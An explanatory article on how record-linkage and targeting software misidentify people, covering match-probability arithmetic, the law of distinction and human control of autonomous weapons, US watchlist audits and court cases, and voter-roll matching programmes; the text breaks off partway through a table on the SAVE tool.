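# Mistaken identity in automated targeting and the law of distinction

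## How a system decides whom a record means, and what the law of war asks

Mistaken identity in automated targeting means acting against the wrong person or thing because a computer system, or someone relying on one, misidentified whom or what a record refers to. Governments use software to compare travellers with watchlists and to match files from different agencies. Armed forces use it to propose people and buildings for attack. These systems all start from a record, such as a name with a date of birth, a phone number or a set of coordinates. The system or its user must then work out which actual person or place the record refers to, called its referent. A mistake about the referent can make a traveller miss a flight or, in war, lead to an attack that kills people and may also break the law of war (which lawyers call international humanitarian law), which forbids attacks on civilians.

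### Three ways to reach the wrong referent

Referent misidentification means acting on one person or object in the belief that it is another, or that it is what an outdated or false record says it is. Three kinds need to be distinguished, because a check that stops one may not stop another. News reports tend to call every such case "mistaken identity".

A link error attaches a record about one person to somebody else. If a father and son share a name, for example, a credit agency may enter the father's unpaid loan in the son's file. In a status error, the system finds the right person or object, but the record is false or out of date. If the police return a stolen car to its owner and nobody clears the database entry, an officer may stop the owner as a thief a week later. In a location error, the searchers want the right person, but the phone, car or building they take to be that person's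 belongs to someone else, or the person is elsewhere. For example, officers trace a man's phone to a flat and find his sister, who took over the phone when he bought a new one.

A few more identifying details would have kept the father's debt out of the son's file. They would not have helped the car owner, because the number plate already identified the car beyond doubt and the error was that the car was listed as stolen. Status errors and location errors are not always distinct. An outdated address is a false entry about the right person, and it becomes a location error once somebody goes there.

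### Scoring a possible match

Deciding whether two records refer to the same person or thing is called entity resolution, or record linkage. It is easy when both databases contain a number that only one person has. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review of the field, explain that analysts often lack such a number, because privacy rules keep agencies from sharing it or because none exists. They must then compare names, dates and addresses that contain typing errors, variant spellings and old entries. One of the review's examples comes from testimony that a United Nations commission gathered about killings in El Salvador's civil war. Two entries have the same date of death, the same municipality and two similar names, one of them garbled. The entries may describe one man twice, or a father and his son.

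Matching records to people usually takes four stages. Software first splits each record into common fields, such as surname and city. It then sorts the records into blocks, for instance by sex and year of birth, and compares only records within a block, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Next it scores the pairs and decides which to link. Finally it merges the linked records into one. Blocking and merging can both cause errors that are hard to notice. A wrong birth year can put two records of the same woman into different blocks, so the software never compares them. After a wrong merge, an analyst sees a single file with no sign that half the entries are about someone else. Binette and Steorts warn that analysts who ignore uncertainty about which records match become overconfident in their later work with the data.

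The most widely used scoring method is the one that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's linkage software Splink, describes the two probabilities that the method assigns to each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people marry, move and mistype, so it mostly measures the quality of the data. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. It is about one half for sex and very small for date of birth.

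When a field agrees, it multiplies the odds of a match by m/u. When it disagrees, it multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally well below 1. The calculation starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds that the two records match before anyone has compared a single field:

posterior odds = prior odds × (m/u for one field) × (m/u for the next field) × …

When a record on a list is compared with a record from a population of about a million, the prior odds that the two describe the same person are one in a million. In this example, the surnames agree, with m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, which multiplies the odds by 95. The full dates of birth also agree, with m = 0.95 and u = 0.00004 (one in 25,000), which multiplies the odds by 23,750. Together, the two agreements multiply the odds by about 2.26 million, so the posterior odds are about 2.3 to 1, a 69% chance that the records describe the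 same person.

When a person's surname and birth date both match a record, that person is the wrong one in roughly three cases out of ten, even if the population searched contains the right one. Among a million strangers, 1% share the surname, which makes 10,000 people, and one in 25,000 of those also shares the birth date. That gives an average of 0.4 false matches. The right person matches on both fields about 90% of the time, which gives an average of 0.9 true matches, so 0.4 of every 1.3 matches are false.

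The result depends heavily on the inputs. If 5% of the population has the surname, as can happen where a few family names are very common, the chance of a true match drops to 31%. If the surname stays rare but the population is ten million, the chance drops to 18%, even though the two records are as similar as before. Adding a field helps in proportion to how unusual agreement on it is. In the original example, agreement on sex can at most double the odds, which raises the chance of a true match from 69% to about 82%.

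Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds on this score. The software links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to a clerk. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) states that no other rule sends fewer pairs to human review for the same error rates, which the user must choose. Binette and Steorts describe Benjamin Tepping's 1968 proposal to decide whether to link a pair by weighing the harm from each kind of mistake. If a false link does 99 times as much harm as a missed match, and correct decisions do no harm, then linking makes sense only when the chance of a true match exceeds 99%. A 69% match would be a poor reason to bomb a house, though it might justify a letter asking someone to confirm their details.

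This multiplication assumes that the fields are independent of one another among true matches and, separately, among non-matches. In the example, two strangers who share a surname must be no more likely than other strangers to share a birth date. Twins violate this assumption, and bad paperwork can too. Splink's guide mentions clerks who enter 1 January when they do not know someone's date of birth. If many of those people come from a region with few surnames, strangers who share a surname will more often share a recorded birth date as well. Suppose they do so once in 10,000 pairs, where the model assumes once in 25,000. The true chance of a match is then 47%, but the software still reports 69%.

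Binette and Steorts report a 2019 comparison in which allowing for dependence between fields improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly, but made little difference when they distinguished people well. The fields in a target list built on partial names, reused phones and estimated ages distinguish people poorly.

### False match rate, precision and base rate

The method can work very well on good records. In 1959 Howard Newcombe and colleagues used an early version of it to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. According to Binette and Steorts, the program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

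Although 0.7% of the links were wrong, the false match rate was far lower, because its denominator is non-matching pairs rather than links. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019) defines it as the probability that a non-matching pair is called a match. Newcombe's two files yield some 3.9 billion possible pairs, nearly all of them non-matching. Each birth could belong to at most one marriage, so there were at most 34,138 links, and 0.7% of those is about 240. The false match rate therefore had to be below one in 16 million for 99.3% of the links to be right.

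The 99.3% is the precision, the share of flagged people who were correctly flagged. Precision is the measure that matters to a person on a list, but nobody can calculate it from the false match rate alone, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of true targets in the population the system searches.

If a system searches one million people for 100 true targets, detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 targets and about 1,000 other people. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are targets, is about 9%. A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 99.9% accurate because it classifies about 999,000 of the million people correctly, but a system that never flagged anybody would be 99.99% accurate.

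Keeping the same system and changing only the number of true targets gives very different lists:

| True targets in one million people | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 990 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | about 990 | 91% |

The arithmetic is the same as in the matching example, with the base rate in place of the prior odds. This is why a test on a sample with many true targets can mislead a buyer who plans to search a whole city. To reach 90% precision with only 100 targets among the million, the system could make at most 11 wrong flags, which means a false match rate of about one in 90,000.

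### Errors along a chain

A targeting system usually makes more than one match. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* with the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. It follows an invented attack step by step. The attack uses technology that, according to its makers, advanced militaries already use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. A phone enters a monitored community centre and sends a text message. A machine translation of the message contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms records connect the SIM card to a 30-year-old man called Christo. An algorithm has used his calls, his social media contacts and street cameras to score him seven out of ten for membership of the enemy army. The system treats anyone who scores seven or more as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms. A drone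 then films four people loading trucks at the centre, and software classifies them by size and gait as men of military age.

Each kind of error could occur in this example. If Christo's cousin carries the phone, the message is the cousin's and the system has made a link error. If Christo phones soldiers because he went to school with them, the score of seven is a status error. If he is at home while the four people load the trucks, the strike is based on a location error, which classification by size and gait cannot reveal.

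Suppose the link is right 95% of the time. When the link is right, the status is right 90% of the time, and when both are right, the location is right 95% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. Of a thousand such targets, nearly 190 would have at least one error, even though each step is right at least 90% of the time. If the link is right only 69% of the time, as in the surname and birth-date example, the chance that all three are right falls to 59%.

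The word "given" matters because the numbers are conditional probabilities. An engineer who measured each step separately and multiplied the results could get a figure that is far too high or too low, because steps often share evidence. For example, if an analyst checks Christo's status against a file that already contains someone else's calls, the analyst will find those calls and the check will seem to succeed. The 81% is the chance that every step is right, not the chance that whoever dies is a lawful target, because a strike that goes astray may hit another soldier, which makes a large difference legally.

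### The treaty rules

The central rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

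Article 51 applies the rule to people by forbidding attacks directed at civilians, who keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Article 52 applies it to objects. A building or vehicle is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

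Under Article 50 of the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person to be one. Similarly, Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt about a place that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a place of worship, a house or a school, to presume that the enemy is not using it for military action. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is neither civilian nor under special protection. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

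These articles require an attacker to judge what a person or object is, not to establish a person's name. A strike that kills one combatant in mistake for another therefore need not breach the rule of distinction, but a strike on a correctly identified man whose file wrongly lists him as a fighter directly raises the question of a breach. The articles set no numerical threshold, and states and lawyers dispute how certain an attacker must be. Still, when a person is flagged by the list with 9% precision, the odds are about ten to one that he is not a target, and it is hard to see how such a flag could remove doubt on its own.

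The time element in Articles 51 and 52 matters for status errors because a record that was correct when an analyst entered it can be false by the time a pilot acts on it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle contributes to military action only while the army uses it that way. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection within seconds.

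In civil wars and wars against armed groups, it is less clear who counts as a civilian. The ICRC's *Civilian person*, an entry in its online casebook, defines civilians in such conflicts as everyone who belongs neither to a state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. Armed groups rarely publish membership rolls, so attackers have to infer membership from conduct, contacts and informants, the kind of inference that produced Christo's score. Additional Protocol I does not govern these conflicts, but the ICRC considers the core of the rules above to be customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

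### Who or what makes the choice

Airwars' invented chain is an example of a decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides. In that chain, an analyst confirmed the score and a commander signed off. By contrast, an autonomous weapon system, as the ICRC defines it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a human has activated it. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when these fit a general target profile, such as the outline and speed of a type of tank.

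Such a weapon need not involve AI. Landmines fit the definition, and so do some guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by its operator does not fit it, because autonomy in navigation alone is not enough. The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems.

A decision-support system proposes a particular person or building, so someone can ask before the attack whether the entry is right. Whether a reviewer can catch an error in the time available is an empirical question. The user of an autonomous weapon has no entry to check. According to the ICRC, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. A weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may fire on similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC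 concludes that the user must judge in advance whether every strike that could occur, across the weapon's whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. It wants a treaty that bans the use of autonomous weapons against people and limits other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

The ICRC holds that the rules on attack presuppose human judgment in the particular case. Some lawyers disagree, reading Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that either a person or a machine could complete, and that a machine might one day complete as well as an officer can. The disagreement matters less for decision-support systems, because a human, at least formally, makes the decision.

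The demand for "meaningful human control" grew out of worry about autonomous weapons. It goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a UK campaign group that shares its name with the protocol's article on the legal review of new weapons. The paper called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Article 36 explains on its website that this means legal decision-making and "deliberative moral reasoning" by human beings for each attack. In general, the demand is that a human have the information, time and power to make or stop a decision to use force.

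The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly through the talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Moyes (2016) developed the idea in *Key elements of meaningful human control* for a meeting of government experts in Geneva. For the same talks, Human Rights Watch's *Memorandum to Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW) Delegates* (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons, which it proposed banning, as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

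UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people had begun to use the phrase without the words "individual attacks", so that it could equally mean control over a weapon system or over its critical functions. The missing words matter for mistaken identity because an officer may have full control of a weapon, in the sense that they can switch it on and off, and still know nothing about the person it is about to hit.

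Rival wordings also multiplied, including "appropriate" and "significant" human judgment. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, the choice of adjective probably matters little. The article cites Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American analysts of military technology, who concluded that informed action is central to the concept, meaning that a person needs enough information to decide whether the attack is lawful. Airwars' analyst had the power to reject Christo's score, but lacked the time to read the evidence and had no way to check the translation.

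The demand has not become treaty law. At a review conference of the weapons convention in Geneva in November 2026, states failed to open negotiations on binding rules. Løvold (2026) reported from the conference, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

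## The US terrorist watchlist and no-fly list

Armies seldom publish how often their target lists are wrong. The US terrorist watchlist is easier to study because government auditors have examined it several times since 2005 and published many of their figures. The watchlist is a database of people whom the US government knows or reasonably suspects to be involved in terrorism, and it includes details such as birth dates and fingerprints to help officials identify them. People on its No Fly List may not board flights to, from, within or over the United States. Those on its Selectee List may fly after extra screening.

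### From a nomination to a stop

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies nominate people for the list, according to *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency. Nominations about international terrorism go through the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified file, while the FBI handles purely domestic ones. The FBI's Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until 2025, accepts or rejects each name. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion, which requires far less evidence than a criminal conviction. A few people are on the list only because of their connection with a suspect.

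The centre sends extracts of the list to the agencies that check air passengers, border crossers and visa applicants, and to the police. When a traveller books a flight or reaches the border, software compares their name with the list. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), the software returns possible matches ranked by probability. Airline staff or border officers discard the obvious mismatches, for instance when the listed man is thirty years older. Doubtful matches go to the agency's own intelligence unit and, if it cannot settle them, to the screening centre. An analyst there, who can read classified files that the officer at the desk cannot see, decides whether the traveller is the listed person. In mid-2006 this took about five minutes on average when a police officer phoned from the roadside, but a traveller at the border could wait several hours.

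Agencies deliberately set the software to return too many names. A strict search for "Mohammed" would miss a suspect whose name a clerk had entered as "Muhamad", and officials considered a missed terrorist worse than a delayed traveller. If they consider it 10,000 times worse, then by the reasoning Tepping applied to record linkage, they should check anyone with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being the listed person, even though almost everyone they check will be someone else.

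This is defensible as long as the check comes before any serious harm, but sometimes it came late. In December 2004 and May 2005, authorities diverted two US-bound flights because of passengers who were found, after the planes landed, not to be on the No Fly List.

### About half of the referrals were wrong

Between December 2003 and January 2006, the screening centre received tens of thousands of potential matches. GAO found that about half were misidentifications, which are link errors because they connect a person to someone else's watchlist record.

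That half is a share of referrals, meaning people whom front-line staff could not rule out. The risk to an ordinary traveller was far lower. The FBI treats the exact number of misidentifications as sensitive, but told GAO it was well below 100,000. US border officers alone handled 431 million crossings in the 2005 fiscal year, so even 100,000 errors would be fewer than one for every 4,000 crossings.

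The figure also leaves out everyone whom an airline clerk or border officer cleared without calling the centre, including passengers who missed flights while a clerk compared birth dates, because the airlines and agencies kept no ready statistics on those cases. If staff discarded nine mismatches for every match they referred, for example, 95% of the software's matches would have been wrong, but the real ratio is unknown.

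### Errors in the records themselves

Most of these misidentifications happened because one name resembled another. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published an audit for which it examined 156 of the list's records. The centre had correctly handled deletion requests for 36 of them, and 15 from a special review of the No Fly List had virtually no errors. The other 105 had already gone through the centre's routine quality checks, but 38% of those still contained errors or inconsistencies.

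Most of the errors were in the details of the records. In 35 records, identifying information differed between the watchlist and related databases. Seven records had not reached every screening system that should have received them, which could have allowed a listed person to obtain a visa. Five had the wrong handling instructions, which tell an officer how cautiously to approach someone. A wrong birth date can lead officers to stop a stranger or let the suspect pass, but it does not mean that the suspect is innocent, so the 38% figure is not an estimate of how many people were listed by mistake.

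The sample's results cannot be generalized to the whole watchlist, which then held about 690,000 records, because the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General chose the sample by judgment rather than at random. Staff had already marked 51 of the sampled records as having problems, such as missing or outdated information.

The special review of the No Fly List is more informative about wrongful listing because the centre set out to check every entry. The review began in July 2006 with 71,872 records. Reviewers moved 22,412 down to the Selectee List and decided that another 5,086, or 7%, belonged on neither list. More than a third of the entries therefore did not meet the centre's own standards for the No Fly List. Correcting them took months, partly because the National Counterterrorism Center and the airlines could process only 500 to 1,000 changes a day. Some records may have stayed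 on the wrong list for about nine months.

### The "35 percent error rate"

A different figure, 35%, became better known. It comes from *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), a later audit by the office that produced the 2007 one. An American Civil Liberties Union press release, *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, quoted one of the organization's directors as saying that "hundreds of thousands of people are being wrongly identified as terrorists".

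For that audit, the screening centre supplied a list of 68,669 identities that the FBI had put forward. About 35% of them, nearly 24,000, had a case label that was outdated or unrelated to terrorism. Labels are filing codes, and a person under active investigation can have the wrong one, so the auditors looked up 101 people with such labels at three field offices. The FBI could justify keeping 39 of them on the list and had to remove 59. Those 59 had stayed on the list for an average of 1,112 days after their cases closed. Two were dead, and screening staff had encountered ten others a total of 49 times.

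If the same share, 58%, held for all 24,000, about 14,000 of the FBI's identities, or roughly 20%, should have been removed, though this is a rough estimate from a small sample. The share was higher among records from FBI headquarters, where the auditors found no current reason to list 31 of the 39 they checked. The Washington Times (2009), which reported that more than one-third of the names were "outdated", was closer to the evidence than the ACLU.

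The ACLU's claim that hundreds of thousands of people were wrongly on the list does not follow from this evidence. The list then held 1.1 million identities, belonging to about 400,000 people, and the FBI's 68,669 were about 6% of the identities. For the claim to be true, about half the people on the list would have had to be there wrongly. Most people on the list came from sources that this count did not cover.

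However, counting bad labels misses errors in properly labelled records. In a separate sample of 85 closed cases, the auditors found that the FBI had kept seven people on the list against its own policy and had been slow to remove 61 more, taking 60 days on average. These status errors can also cause link errors. While the removals were pending, officials mistook at least one traveller for a former suspect who should no longer have been on the list.

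### Who complains, and who does not

Since 2007 travellers have been able to complain through a single office, the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. US persons, meaning citizens, nationals and permanent residents, sent it roughly 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Most were unrelated to the watchlist; some travellers, for example, had been randomly selected for a check. GAO counted 289 that concerned the watchlist. The table lists these alongside the complaints that the screening centre closed in an earlier period, as reported by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

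| Outcome | All complaints closed by the centre, January 2005 to February 2007 | Watchlist inquiries by US persons, December 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list, misidentified | 52 | 21 |
| On the list, removed | 76 | 88 |
| On the list, record modified (earlier period) or status downgraded (later period) | 97 | 9 |
| On the list, no change | 136 | 171 |
| Unrelated to the list | 27 | left out of the count |
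| Total | 388 | 289 |

In the later period, 268 of the 289 people were actually on the list, and 97 of them (36%) came off it or moved to a milder category. Some of those 97 entries may have been justified when an agency made them. The person may since have cut ties with a suspect, or an investigation may have ended.

Link errors made up about half of the referrals to the centre but only 21 of the 289 inquiries. This is probably because a wrongly matched person whom an analyst clears within minutes often has no reason to write, while a listed person may have trouble on every trip.

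People who never complain make the true number of errors larger than these counts, by an unknown amount. The government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is on the list, so most listed people do not know. Nearly all of them are also outside GAO's figures because they are foreigners. According to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, counted more than one million people on the list, of whom about 6,000 were Americans. (Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) gave a total twice as high. The centre publishes none.)

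If 6,000 is roughly right, fewer than one in twenty listed Americans complained during the period. It would be wrong to apply the 36% to the others. People who believe they are listed by mistake are probably more likely to complain than people who know why they are listed, which would make the 36% too high as an estimate for everyone listed. But someone with a baseless entry who rarely flies may never notice it, which would make the estimate too low.

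### Ibrahim: the wrong boxes on a form

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport in January 2005 to fly home via Hawaii. Police handcuffed and held her for about two hours because she was on the No Fly List. She flew the next day, but the State Department revoked her student visa while she was abroad.

Judge William Alsup's findings in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) explained how Ibrahim had been put on the No Fly List by mistake. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a nomination form that listed several databases, with instructions to tick those in which she should *not* appear. He misread the instructions and left the No Fly List box empty, which put her on the list when he had meant to keep her off it. He learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013. By the time of the trial, the government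 conceded that she posed no threat to national security.

Ibrahim's case involved a status error, so checking her birth date or fingerprints would only have confirmed that she was the listed woman. Someone could catch the error only by comparing the entry with what the agent had intended.

The complaints process did not make that comparison for her. She applied for redress in 2005 and about a year later received a standard letter saying that the agency had corrected her records where necessary. It did not say whether she had ever been on the list. She learned the truth because she sued and her case reached trial.

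Judge Alsup ordered the government to trace the mistaken entry through its databases and remove or correct it everywhere. He wrote that once such information enters the watchlist, it can spread through connected systems "like a bad credit report that will never go away". The order did not restore her visa.

### Ramirez: a terrorist alert from a name alone

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, concerned a faulty credit report. TransUnion, one of the largest American credit agencies, sold businesses an alert that compared customers with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom Americans may not do business. That list is separate from the FBI's watchlist. The software compared only first and last names.

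In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car instead. Ramirez was not on the Treasury's list. Unlike the error in Ibrahim's case, this was a link error, and more data would probably have prevented it. TransUnion had already lost a similar case in a federal appeals court in 2010. It had matched Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, to a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971, although it had Cortez's birth date on file.

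Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months at issue, while no business had seen the files of the other 6,332. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the false alerts and could claim damages for it in federal court. The dissenting justices thought that being labelled a potential terrorist in one's own credit file was enough harm to sue over.

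The ruling affects when such errors come to light, because a person with a false alert in their file may have to wait until someone acts on it before a federal court will award anything. The 8,185 people in the case had all asked to see their files and received a letter from TransUnion about the alert, so the case excluded anyone who never asked.

### Which remedies need a complaint

Checking dates of birth would have spared Cortez, and it can prevent a mistaken match before anyone is stopped. In 2004 and 2005 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, ran tests which indicated that more identifying details could reduce misidentifications. It took over name matching from the airlines between 2009 and 2010 through its Secure Flight programme, and now requires each passenger's full name, date of birth and sex. How much this helped is unclear, because GAO's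 *Secure Flight* (2014) found that the TSA had no measure of how often its system made matching errors.

The benefit also depends on the quality of the list. In the 2009 audit, FBI agents had learned a new official identifier, such as a passport number, in 12 of 56 open cases, but had failed to add it to the watchlist record in eight of those 12.

The TSA's cleared list is for people whom the software repeatedly and wrongly matches to somebody on the watchlist. Applicants send in identity documents, and those who succeed can receive a seven-digit redress number to enter when booking. More than 30,000 people had applied by December 2005, and the TSA had cleared the vast majority of them. When airlines still did the matching, many cleared passengers still had to queue at the ticket desk, because the cleared list only shortened the check. A redress number can prevent a repeated link error, but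 it would not have helped Ibrahim, who was on the watchlist herself.

Since February 2006, US border officers who stop the wrong person have added a note to their database so that the same record does not trigger another inspection when that person returns. The traveller does not have to file a complaint. GAO reported that by September 2006 officers had made more than 10,300 such notes and avoided more than 7,200 unnecessary inspections.

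People who are on the list have a harder task. US persons on the No Fly List can ask for confirmation that they are listed and, where possible, the reasons. Nine did so during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, one had been moved to a milder category and eight were still waiting. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2025) noted that people who contest a listing must do so without access to the classified information behind it.

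Regular reviews of the files cover people who do not know they are listed, as the review of the No Fly List did in 2006. However, officials told CBS that the screening centre had too few staff to audit every file regularly, Axios reported. In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations, including an annual review of the National Counterterrorism Center's nominations of US persons and closer monitoring of the screening centre's own reviews. By August 2025 the agencies had carried out one, which concerned how quickly the Department of Homeland Security handles complaints.

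Redress numbers, the cleared list, appeals and lawsuits can help only a victim who is alive, knows that something went wrong and can write to an office. The border officers' notes can help only someone who travels again. If a list is used to choose whom to kill, only better identifying data and a review of the file can protect a misidentified person, and both must come before the strike.

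## Linked government databases: voter rolls and student visas

Watchlist software mostly checks one traveller at a time. Government agencies also compare whole databases, and a single comparison can give officials thousands of names to act on. Three American programmes of this kind failed in different ways. Interstate Crosscheck compared states' voter rolls to find people registered twice. SAVE, a federal tool, compares voter rolls with citizenship records. In spring 2025, immigration officials compared the names of 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI crime index.

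### Crosscheck: strangers who share a name and a birthday

The Kansas secretary of state's office started the Crosscheck programme in December 2005. Each member state submitted its voter roll and got back a list of its voters who shared a first name, last name and date of birth with a voter in another member state. In 2012 the programme handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million of them.

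A matching full name and birth date is good evidence that two records describe the same person when an official has only those two records to compare, but it is poor evidence in very large files because there are so many pairs to compare. The 126 million vote records from the 2012 presidential election form about 8,000 trillion pairs. Even if only one in three billion pairs of strangers matched on name and birth date, the file would contain about 2.7 million coincidental matches.

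It actually contains about three million matching pairs. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, worked out how many of these could be people who voted twice. They estimated how many matches coincidence alone would produce and subtracted that number from the total, without trying to decide which pairs were genuine.

They began with all voters who had the same name and year of birth. For example, 100 such voters form 4,950 pairs. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, one pair in 365 shares a birthday, which makes 13.6 matches even if nobody votes twice. If c is the chance that two of these voters share a birthday, then:

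estimated double votes = (matching pairs − all pairs × c) / (1 − c)

If the file contained 16 matching pairs for that name and year, the estimate would be about 2.4 double votes. Adding up the estimates for every name and year gives the national figure.

Birthdays are unevenly spread. Americans called June were often born in June, those called Josefina on 19 March, the name's feast day, and fewer babies are born at weekends. People with the same name are therefore more likely to share a birthday by chance, and a cruder method would count these matches as fraud. Goel and colleagues found that 14% of the records had a birthday on the first of a month, when about 3% would be normal. Some of these dates were probably placeholders, so the researchers excluded those records, along with seven states whose data looked unreliable.

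The remaining 104 million votes included 763,133 matching pairs. An estimated 21,724 of these were double votes, so about 97% of the matches were two different people. The national estimate was one double vote per 4,000 votes, which may be too high because poll workers sometimes credit a vote to the wrong person. In 2004, for example, Charles Jeter Jr., later a state representative, voted in North Carolina, and his mother voted in South Carolina. A poll manager's mistake there led her to sign next to her son's old registration, so he appeared to have voted twice. If clerks made such mistakes in 1.3% of records, the mistakes would explain every apparent double vote. The researchers' audit of Philadelphia's poll books suggested that errors explain at least some of them and perhaps nearly all.

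Iowa gave the researchers the lists it had received from Crosscheck, which allowed a more direct test. For many pairs of registrations, the lists showed whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers matched. Among pairs where both registrations had been used to vote and both sets of digits were known, 99.5% had different digits and so belonged to different people. The statistical method had predicted 99.4% for the Crosscheck states.

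Requiring those four digits to agree would remove nearly all the false matches. In 1,000 such pairs, about five refer to one person and 995 to two different people. Strangers share the digits in only one of every 10,000 pairs, so the rule would keep the five true matches and, on average, 0.1 false ones.

But a correct match did not always justify cancelling a registration. The Iowa lists contained roughly 26,000 pairs that the researchers could identify as one person registered in two states. Fewer than ten of these people had used both registrations to vote in 2012, while more than 2,500 had used only the earlier one. An Indiana law required local registrars to cancel the Indiana registration if it was the earlier of two that shared a name and birth date. Goel and colleagues calculated that, for each double vote it prevented, such a policy would cancel more than 300 registrations used to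 cast seemingly legitimate votes. Having two registrations is usually a sign that somebody has moved house, and is very weak evidence that they vote twice.

Crosscheck's results led many counties to delete eligible voters, according to *Advancement on Security Applications of Private Intersection Sum Protocol* (2023), a cryptography paper that proposes a more private way for states to compare voter rolls. Kansas suspended the programme indefinitely in December 2019 to settle a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union's Kansas branch.

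### SAVE: citizens with out-of-date records

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system. For years, its main use was to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Election officials had to pay for each search and could search only by a voter's immigration number, which registration forms do not ask for.

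In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data. USCIS added Social Security Administration records so that states could upload entire voter rolls and search by full Social Security number or just the last four digits. A USCIS official told an activist group that the agency had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks.

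According to emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, SAVE first looks up the voter's citizenship in Social Security data. If that data does not show that the voter is a citizen, SAVE then searches Homeland Security's own databases, where it can be hard to find all the records on one person.

The order matters because many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. Putterman (2026), in *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*, explains that the Social Security Administration has historically relied on new citizens to come in and report the change. Someone who got a number on a work visa in 2005 and became a citizen in 2015 may still be listed as a foreigner in its files. Homeland Security has the naturalisation record, but when states began their bulk searches, SAVE could reach some of the most accurate records only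 through the person's immigration number, which it could not always find. When this second step failed, the outdated Social Security entry from the first step stayed uncorrected.

Voters born in the United States rarely have this problem. It affects naturalised adults, people who became citizens automatically as children when a parent naturalised, and people who were born abroad to American parents and never obtained an official record of their citizenship.

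Officials in Texas and Missouri were among the first to use the expanded tool, and many of the voters it flagged turned out to be citizens:

| Place | Flagged as possible noncitizens | Later cleared | Share cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | at least 14% |
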